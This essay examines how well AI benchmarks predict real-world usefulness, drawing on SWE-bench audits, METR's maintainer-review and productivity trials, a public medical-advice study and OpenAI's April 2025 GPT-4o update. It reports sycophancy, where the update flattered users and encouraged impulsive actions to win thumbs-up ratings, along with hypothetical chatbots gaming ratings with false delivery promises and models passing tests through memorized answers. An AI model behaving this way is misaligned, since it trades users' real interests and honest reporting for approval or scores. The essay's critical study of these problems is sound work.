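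Hardt himself doubts that the old stability extends to language models. Their developers train them on huge collections of web text, so an evaluator doesn't know which models have already been trained on material like the test. He compares this to choosing between a better student who did not prepare and a worse one who did. One remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. He sees no such remedy for benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

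*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) reports that conventional benchmark rankings were a poor guide to how 35 model configurations performed on office tasks such as searching files and querying databases. Newer models did not always beat older ones. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor that was introducing its own benchmark. The study is some evidence against assuming that rankings transfer between sets of tasks, but it says little about real use because it compares one set of test tasks with another.

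A buyer can use a reliable ranking to identify the best of five models, but not to tell whether any of them is good enough to use. In the invented case above, the ranking itself is wrong, since the version that scores 80 percent delivers less accepted work than the version that scores 60 percent.

### How SWE-bench tasks are built and graded

The history of SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks, shows how much effort it takes to keep even the scores sound. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the problems.

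Software grades each fix by running tests that are hidden from the model. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should keep passing, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Programmers wrote these tests to check a specific change, not to recognize every correct solution. OpenAI found that some tests rejected correct fixes and that many issue descriptions were too vague to specify what the tests required. In 2024 it asked experienced software engineers to examine 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported Verified scores with each major model release.

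Scores also depend on the setup used to run the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents the research organization's own runs of the benchmark, reports that a major upgrade to its tools, test environments and limits in February 2026 raised models' performance significantly. Someone who saw only the higher scores could have wrongly concluded that the models themselves had improved.

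### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and another team checked any flaws they reported.

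The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems:

| Fault | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on details that a correct fix does not need | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check for behavior that the description does not request | 18.8% | The original change fixed three issues, but the description covers only one |
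| Other faults | 5.1% | |

In the narrow example, the issue is a request to add support for type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Type hints are notes about what kind of data a function expects. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a model can do everything requested in the issue and still fail because it gave its function another name.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, so it is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, not far above what the best models had already scored.

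However, some models passed problems that looked impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled this parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI then looked for leaked answers more systematically. For each problem in the benchmark, it gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original human fix. GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they had memorized. A judge model rated how much specific information each one revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions. All three models could reproduce original fixes or details of problem statements for certain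 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of another from little more than the problem's ID number.

OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The probe shows that this exposure occurred, but the published examples do not show how much it raised any model's score. OpenAI is not a neutral auditor because it competes on this benchmark, but other researchers can check the faulty tests themselves. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed".

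### The recommendation that OpenAI withdrew

Deng and Da (2025) designed the benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* at Scale AI to be harder to memorize and closer to professional work. It has 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained projects, including business applications, and many would take a professional hours or days. Some problems are not public. Deng and Da say that people verified all the problems and that each has enough context to be solvable.

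On the 731 public problems, the best pass rate climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI examined those problems much as it had examined Verified, and published the results as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious problems, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each problem. The first review identified 200 broken problems, or 27.4 percent of the 731, and the engineers identified 249, or 34.1 percent.

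Narrow tests and missing requirements turned up again, along with misleading descriptions and tests with such low coverage that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers and the agent-based review differed most on low coverage. Engineers considered it the main fault in 9.4 percent of the 731 problems, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-based review. Neither covered the 445 problems that the filter had passed over, so the true number of broken problems could be higher.

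These figures also imply that the top score included many undeserved or lucky passes. If 27.4 percent of the problems are broken, a model that solved every sound problem and no broken one would score 72.6 percent, or 65.9 percent by the engineers' count. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so at least 7.7 points of its score, or 14.4 by the engineers' count, came from problems that reviewers considered broken. The model may have guessed unstated requirements, remembered them, or benefited from lax tests.

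OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It now hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of taking problems from the records of open-source projects.

### Broken tests, leaked answers and unrepresentative tasks

People can repair the two faults in these episodes, broken tests and leaked answers. Reviewers can find a broken test by comparing it with the task description, then rewrite or remove it. Developers can deal with leaked answers by writing new problems and keeping them private. Answers can also leak inside the test environment, because a project's files often contain a log of later changes, including the human fix. Epoch AI deletes that part of the log. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on an AI model for scientific work, describes a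 similar change to the official environment of SWE-Bench Pro.

Suppose both repairs worked perfectly, so that every test accepted all correct fixes and no others, and no model had seen any of the answers. The score would then be a fair estimate of how often a model can resolve issues of this kind, but it would not show whether such issues represent the work that the bank's programmers do. Somebody has already described every SWE-bench problem in writing, judged it worth solving, and solved it, with automated tests to confirm the fix. Yet much of a programmer's job is deciding which problems are worth solving, or finding out what a colleague meant.

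Repairing the tests can make a benchmark less representative. The reviewers who produced Verified made it fairer to models by removing problems with vague descriptions. But bank employees often write vague requests, and a model that handles only clear ones may disappoint them. OpenAI notes that the original issues often involved long exchanges between the people running a project and its contributors. Leaving these exchanges out makes the test cleaner, but it then measures a narrower skill.

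Whether a benchmark's tasks represent real use is partly a matter of judgment. Deng and Da made a serious attempt to improve on SWE-bench in this respect by using longer, more commercial problems. But tasks can look realistic without being representative, so someone has to compare the scores with what people do with the results.

### What project maintainers made of code that passed

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, made such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 code changes that five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 of the 500 problems. METR asked them to judge each change as they would in their normal work and say whether they would merge it into the project. The maintainers did not know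 whether a person or a model had written the code.

Maintainers sometimes disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that these projects had merged years before, and they accepted 68 percent. METR treated this as the best result anyone could expect in the study and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, a raw rate of 34 percent would become an adjusted rate of 50 percent. Without this adjustment, METR would have blamed the models for rejections that human work also receives.

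The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the automated tests after the adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been merged. Some of these were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

The result resembles the invented case in that acceptance is well below the pass rate, but there is much less evidence that the gap is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. Unlike in the invented case, accepted work increased over the period.

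METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a change after criticism and resubmit it, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review conditions were also artificial, because the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, the issues were old, and the maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes. They represented only three projects, and newer models may do better.

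METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would have rejected. OpenAI's audit casts some doubt on this assumption, since it found many tests that reject correct work. METR checked a sample of 31 failing changes covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. With a sample that small, the true rate could be almost 20 percent. But when METR recalculated its results using the rate from its sample, they hardly changed.

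Merging is itself only a proxy for usefulness. In trials of developer productivity, METR has studied the separate question of whether AI-written code saves anyone time.

### Medical advice to members of the public

The gap can be even wider when the user has to do part of the work. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person might consider. Participants read a scenario as if it had happened to them, chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice.

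The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a human user.

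| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People assisted by a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right response about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. A health service that looked only at how the models performed alone would have expected them to help people greatly in naming conditions.

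In the transcripts of their conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66 to 73 percent of cases, compared with 91 to 99 percent when they had the full scenario. One reason was that participants left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

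Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions on the same conditions as the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60 percent pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent while the people using it scored below 20 percent.

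The researchers then replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. This looks more like real use than an exam does, but it predicted real users' results poorly. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than people did. Their results in each scenario were weakly related to those of real users for choosing the right response, and unrelated for naming conditions.

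The study also bears on Hardt's point about rankings. Working alone, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming relevant conditions, but in conversation with people it mentioned one most often. The differences in conversation are within the margin of error, so they do not establish that the ranking changed. Still, the ranking of the models working alone was no help in choosing one for the public.

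The study used written scenarios, so nobody was ill or frightened. The researchers gathered the data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Newer ones may be better at asking patients for missing details. The researchers do not say whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users or only widen the gap between the two. They recommend testing such systems with real people before offering them to the public.

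### How common weak validity is

Programming and medicine may not be representative of benchmarks in general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Andrew Bean, who led the review, also led the medical study. A language model helped narrow down the candidates, and then 29 experts examined the papers and recorded how each one defined the ability it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

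Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. Most (78.2 percent) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. About 12 percent of the benchmarks took all their tasks from easily available material, and another 27 percent took some of their tasks from it. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53.4 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2 percent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

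Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Uncertainty matters even in simple comparisons. On a benchmark of 500 independent tasks, a model that scores 80 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a two-point lead over another model may be due to chance.

The review makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately;
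- keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability;
- explain the drawbacks of any reused data;
- test for leaked answers, and hold some tasks back;
- report uncertainty when comparing models;
- study the errors that models make;
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

The paper applies them to GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. It finds GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though leaked answers have probably raised scores over time. The same scores are weaker evidence of logical reasoning, a much broader ability.

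The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and these may be better or worse than the rest. Most papers had a single main reviewer. In a sample of 46 that the team reviewed twice, agreement was only moderate, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Following the recommendations would probably have prevented many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. But while the checklist includes explaining why a benchmark is relevant to real applications, it does not require evidence of outcomes from those applications. A careful team could satisfy every item and still not know how many passing answers users would accept.

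### Attempts to quantify construct validity

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Ryan Kearns, who also worked on the review, tries to replace such explanations with a statistical model. Kearns took the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and common sense. The method, borrowed from research on human intelligence, assumes that a few hidden abilities produce the scores, and works out what those abilities could be from how scores on different tasks rise and fall together.

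The borrowed method gave a misleading answer when applied directly to AI models. One dominant ability accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks had in common. Kearns argues that this mostly reflects the size of the models, because bigger models tend to do better at everything, though other researchers had taken a similar result as a sign of general ability in AI. After adding size to the calculation, Kearns found three main abilities, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variation. The tasks that depended most on the third involved several steps of reasoning.

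If these abilities are real, they should help predict scores on a task left out of the calculation. Kearns tested this by leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Kearns also acknowledges that the puzzles are contrived and all multiple-choice, and that the data cannot show that any ability causes the scores.

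Kearns calls this the first viable way of quantifying construct validity for language models, which seems too strong. The calculation can show whether tests that supposedly measure the same skill agree, and a test that disagrees with all the others needs an explanation. But its only inputs are benchmark scores and model sizes, so the argument from identical scores fully applies to it. Scores on nineteen puzzles could agree perfectly even if all the puzzles were equally remote from the bank's work.

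Freiesleben and Zezulka propose a procedure in which researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which the scores would support it, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For SWE-bench Verified, the initial conclusion might be that a model scoring 60 percent can resolve 60 percent of the issues in open-source projects. This requires maintainers to accept the code that passes, and METR's study is evidence that they often would not. The narrower conclusion is that maintainers of three Python projects would merge about half of the passing changes from five models that were released up to late 2025 and worked without feedback. This is much less than most people want from a benchmark score, and the bank would still have to find out what its own programmers accept.

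## Measuring effects in use and recognizing displacement

The bank can learn what its programmers accept only by collecting outcome evidence. The methods differ greatly in price and in what they miss. In a report on its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) describes randomized trials as carefully controlled but very expensive, data from wide deployment as plentiful but hard to interpret, and surveys as cheap but flawed. Most organizations will need several methods, because a change that harms users can look harmless in any one of them.

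### Comparing versions

Suppose the parcel company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot gets more parcels to their owners. In a randomized comparison, which companies usually call an A/B test, software assigns each customer to the old or the new version by chance, and the company compares the two groups' results. Since only chance decides who gets which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version itself. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. If results get worse in December, the reason may be that more parcels go missing that month.

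An A/B test detects effects only on what the company records. If the company records only star ratings, even a careful test measures only the effect on that proxy. The test provides evidence about outcomes only if the company also records deliveries and refunds. It also misses effects on people outside the test, such as a neighbor who receives the wrong parcels, and an improved average can hide harm to a small group. A company with many users and the right software can run such tests cheaply, but a hospital with forty eligible patients a month may need years to complete one.

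Most A/B tests last days or weeks, after which everyone gets the winning version. A company can instead keep a small group of users, perhaps 2 percent, on the old version for six months or a year. Comparing this holdout group with other users can reveal effects that build up slowly, such as customers learning to trust confident promises and no longer checking on their parcels. It can also show the combined effect of ten updates that each seemed harmless. But the company has to maintain old software and withhold improvements from some customers. If the new version fixes something dangerous, keeping people on the old one is hard to defend.

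Some outcomes take time. The parcel company's declared purpose is for customers to get a parcel or a refund within 14 days, so no test can settle the matter on the third day. Waiting costs little money, but it is hard for a developer that updates its model every few weeks, and some customers will drop out of the records in the meantime. The company could look for an early sign that has predicted the later outcome in the past. That sign is another proxy, so the company has to keep checking it against the outcome.

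### Reading conversations and asking people

In an audit, qualified people judge a random sample of conversations against a written standard. This is often the most direct way to measure what a rating leaves out, such as whether the advice was correct. The main drawback is the time it takes. At 15 minutes each, 800 conversations take 200 hours to review. Reviewers also can't see what the user did after the conversation. They should not know which version of the system they are reading, and two of them should judge some of the same conversations to show how often they disagree.

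A small audit will also miss rare harms. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI analyzed a sample of ChatGPT conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users. That would be about 560,000 people, but a random sample of 400 users would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of them.

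Complaints are better at revealing rare harms. They take little effort to collect, arrive quickly, and can describe problems nobody thought to measure. But their number depends on how easy it is to complain, and people complain only if they know something went wrong. If a chatbot persuades a man to put his savings into a hopeless business, he may be grateful for the encouragement and not complain. People who are affected by the system but never use it may not know where to complain.

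Surveys can reach some of these people and cover things that no record contains, such as whether a user understood the advice. They are poor at measuring what would have happened otherwise. METR asked 349 technical workers how AI tools had changed their work. The median answers were a 3-fold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff, who knew of earlier research on how people misjudge such effects, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and is confident that both had overstated the gain.

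The people who answered the survey may also differ from those who did not, which is a common problem with surveys. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. The parcel company would do better to ask customers whether their parcel came than how much the chatbot helped.

In expert trial use, testers who know the product well try out the new version freely and report anything that bothers them. This takes perhaps a week of a few people's time. Before any customer sees the new version, they can notice faults that no test covers. However, they can't tell how common a fault is, and they aren't typical users. Managers may also struggle to weigh a tester's hunch against a precise percentage.

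Finally, a company can pair its proxy with a second metric, chosen to fall if the first is gamed. For example, if ratings rise because the chatbot promises delivery dates it cannot know, the share of cases that stay closed for two weeks should fall as disappointed customers come back. Once automated, such a metric takes almost no work to run. However, it catches only the kinds of gaming its designers foresaw, and it will lose its value if the developer starts to train on it. It is also useless if the same behavior raises both metrics, as may happen when a chatbot flatters its users and gets both more approval and more return visits.

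### When approval rises and correct advice falls

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that advises residents on housing benefits, and the city randomly assigns each resident to the current version or a new one. Approval, the share of rated conversations that receive a thumbs-up, is 70 percent for the current version and 73 percent for the new one. Caseworkers also audit 400 random conversations from each version. They find correct advice in 352 of the current version's conversations (88 percent) and 324 of the new version's (81 percent).

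The difference is 7 percentage points. To see how much of it could be luck, the city computes its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one pair of samples to another:

√(0.88 × 0.12/400 + 0.81 × 0.19/400) ≈ 0.0255, or about 2.5 points.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, either way, so it runs from about 2 to 12 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 studies. If the chatbot handles a million conversations a year, the best estimate is that 70,000 more of them contain wrong advice, with a plausible range of 20,000 to 120,000.

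This is enough evidence to keep the current version and find out what went wrong with the new one, but not to conclude that the drop is larger than, say, 5 points. The caseworkers should also compare how serious the 76 wrong answers from the new version and the 48 from the old one are, because giving a tenant an outdated phone number matters much less than wrongly telling her that she has no right to appeal.

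The 3-point gain in approval does not offset the 7-point loss in correctness. The city collects approval ratings because it assumes that people approve of good advice, and the audit is a reason to doubt that assumption. Weighing the gain against the loss would treat the proxy as part of the goal. Collecting 20,000 ratings per version could make the city confident that approval had risen by 2 to 4 points, but it would not improve the advice.

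With 100 conversations per version and the same percentages, the interval would run from a drop of about 17 points to a gain of about 3, and a manager who wanted to launch could say that the audit had found no significant decline. A rule that stops a launch only when an audit proves harm therefore gives managers who want to launch a reason to keep audits small. The city could instead decide in advance to launch only if the interval rules out a drop of more than 3 points. Under that rule, the city would not launch the new version after either audit. Estimating the difference to within 2 points either way would take about 2,500 conversations per version, or 1,250 hours of reviewing at 15 minutes per conversation.

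### How OpenAI trained and tested the April 2025 update

A real case with some of the same features began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was markedly sycophantic, with responses that pleased users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts, the longer of which is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025).

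According to that account, OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of the signals shape the resulting model.

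OpenAI did not publish its formula or weights, but a weighted average with invented numbers shows why they matter. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and two signals rate two possible replies.

| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with weights of 90% and 10% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

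Training favors the candid reply with the weights in the fourth column and the flattering one with those in the last column, although neither signal's score for either reply has changed.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and added fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time cannot reveal an effect that appears only when they are combined.

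Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions without live users. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and the company had already discussed the risk.

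OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because the signals from users were positive, and has since called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and people were soon mocking it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By late Tuesday all users had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

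### Where the New York Times account differs

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

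OpenAI's account doesn't mention return rates, but it is compatible with the Times account because the "usage patterns" it says its A/B tests measure, alongside thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, could include them. OpenAI's account suggests that users liked the update and the company misread their feedback. The Times reports that the update also did well on return rate, a business measure that had become important to the product team by April.

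The accounts conflict more directly over the testers. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be literally true, since a Slack channel may not count as a formal flag. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the testers had identified the fault by name, and "slightly off" understates what they knew.

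The two accounts differ less over the cause. OpenAI names several changes that may have acted together, whereas the Times reports that teams identified a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Both explanations include the thumbs signal.

The accounts also differ on how far the rollback solved the problem. OpenAI said users were back on a version with more balanced responses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, called GG, dated from late March and was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called too sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Both accounts have limits, since OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and some of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, but Altman's public remark supports the Times on this point.

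### The evidence that should have stopped the launch

The testers' unease should have stopped the launch, at least long enough for OpenAI to investigate it, because their reports were the only evidence in the review that concerned the model's behavior itself. OpenAI weighed good test results against these subjective impressions as if both addressed the same question, but the offline tests did not measure sycophancy. The A/B tests measured much the same kind of user approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win, so good ratings showed that the training had worked but gave little evidence of whether it had the right goal. Return rates had the same weakness.

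Testers are sometimes wrong, and a company that abandoned an update whenever somebody felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI could have delayed the launch instead of canceling it, written a few hundred prompts in which the user is mistaken or proposes something foolish, and compared how often HH and earlier versions went along. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to the Times. A delay of a week or two would have been minor compared with the risk of sending the update to the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

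If GG was already too sycophantic, comparing HH with GG alone would have made the new version look better than it was. A holdout group still using a version from the previous autumn would have given OpenAI a sounder baseline.

OpenAI also had weaker warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails came from a self-selected few and concerned earlier versions, so they were better grounds for an investigation than for stopping this update. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers had also surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may use a chatbot more. But it gave OpenAI a reason to test a linking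 assumption that a spokesperson later described to the Times. The spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

### The changes OpenAI promised

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's two accounts, appeared on April 29. In it, the company said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with users who enjoy flattery at first but soon tire of it, but less with those who remain happily deluded for months, because long-term satisfaction still measures approval.

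In its May account, OpenAI went further and promised to treat faults in behavior, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec. It would sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

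The commitment to block launches on qualitative evidence matters most, since it addresses the decision that went wrong. A sycophancy test would have caught this update, but there may be no test for the next fault. OpenAI did not say how much unease would be enough to block a launch, or who could insist on a delay if the managers responsible for growth disagreed.

### METR's first trial of AI coding tools

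Even a well-designed outcome measure can stop working, as METR's researchers documented in their own trials of AI coding tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, which lasted two hours on average. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal odds, and paid the programmers $150 an hour.

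Earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise those numbers without making anyone more productive, because it may write longer code or split one change into three. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before random assignment and measuring how long it took.

Becker and colleagues found that skilled programmers working on large projects they already knew well took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent. A company that relied on its programmers' impressions would have concluded that AI was saving time when it was adding time. The study covered tools from February to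 June 2025, and Becker and colleagues said that it did not rule out benefits in other settings or from later models.

### Why the second trial could not replace it

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The main reason was that more and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

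Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). One participant completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Time had also become harder to measure, because people would start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they waited.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 10 percent of the time on six of them and 80 percent on the other four, for an average saving of 38 percent. If she keeps those four out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of about 10 percent, however carefully the researchers randomize the remaining six.

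The raw results had still moved toward a benefit. For the 10 programmers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the bias makes these figures a likely lower bound on the true benefit. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. It estimated a time saving of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, but it could not include the tasks programmers never submitted.

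METR's current view therefore differs greatly from its 2025 result. It believes AI was probably speeding these programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its trial as only very weak evidence of how much. It has since studied a broader question at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, again with great uncertainty.

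This later estimate is not a direct substitute for a trial. It rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, and outsiders cannot fully check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with it. METR gave such reports very little weight, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

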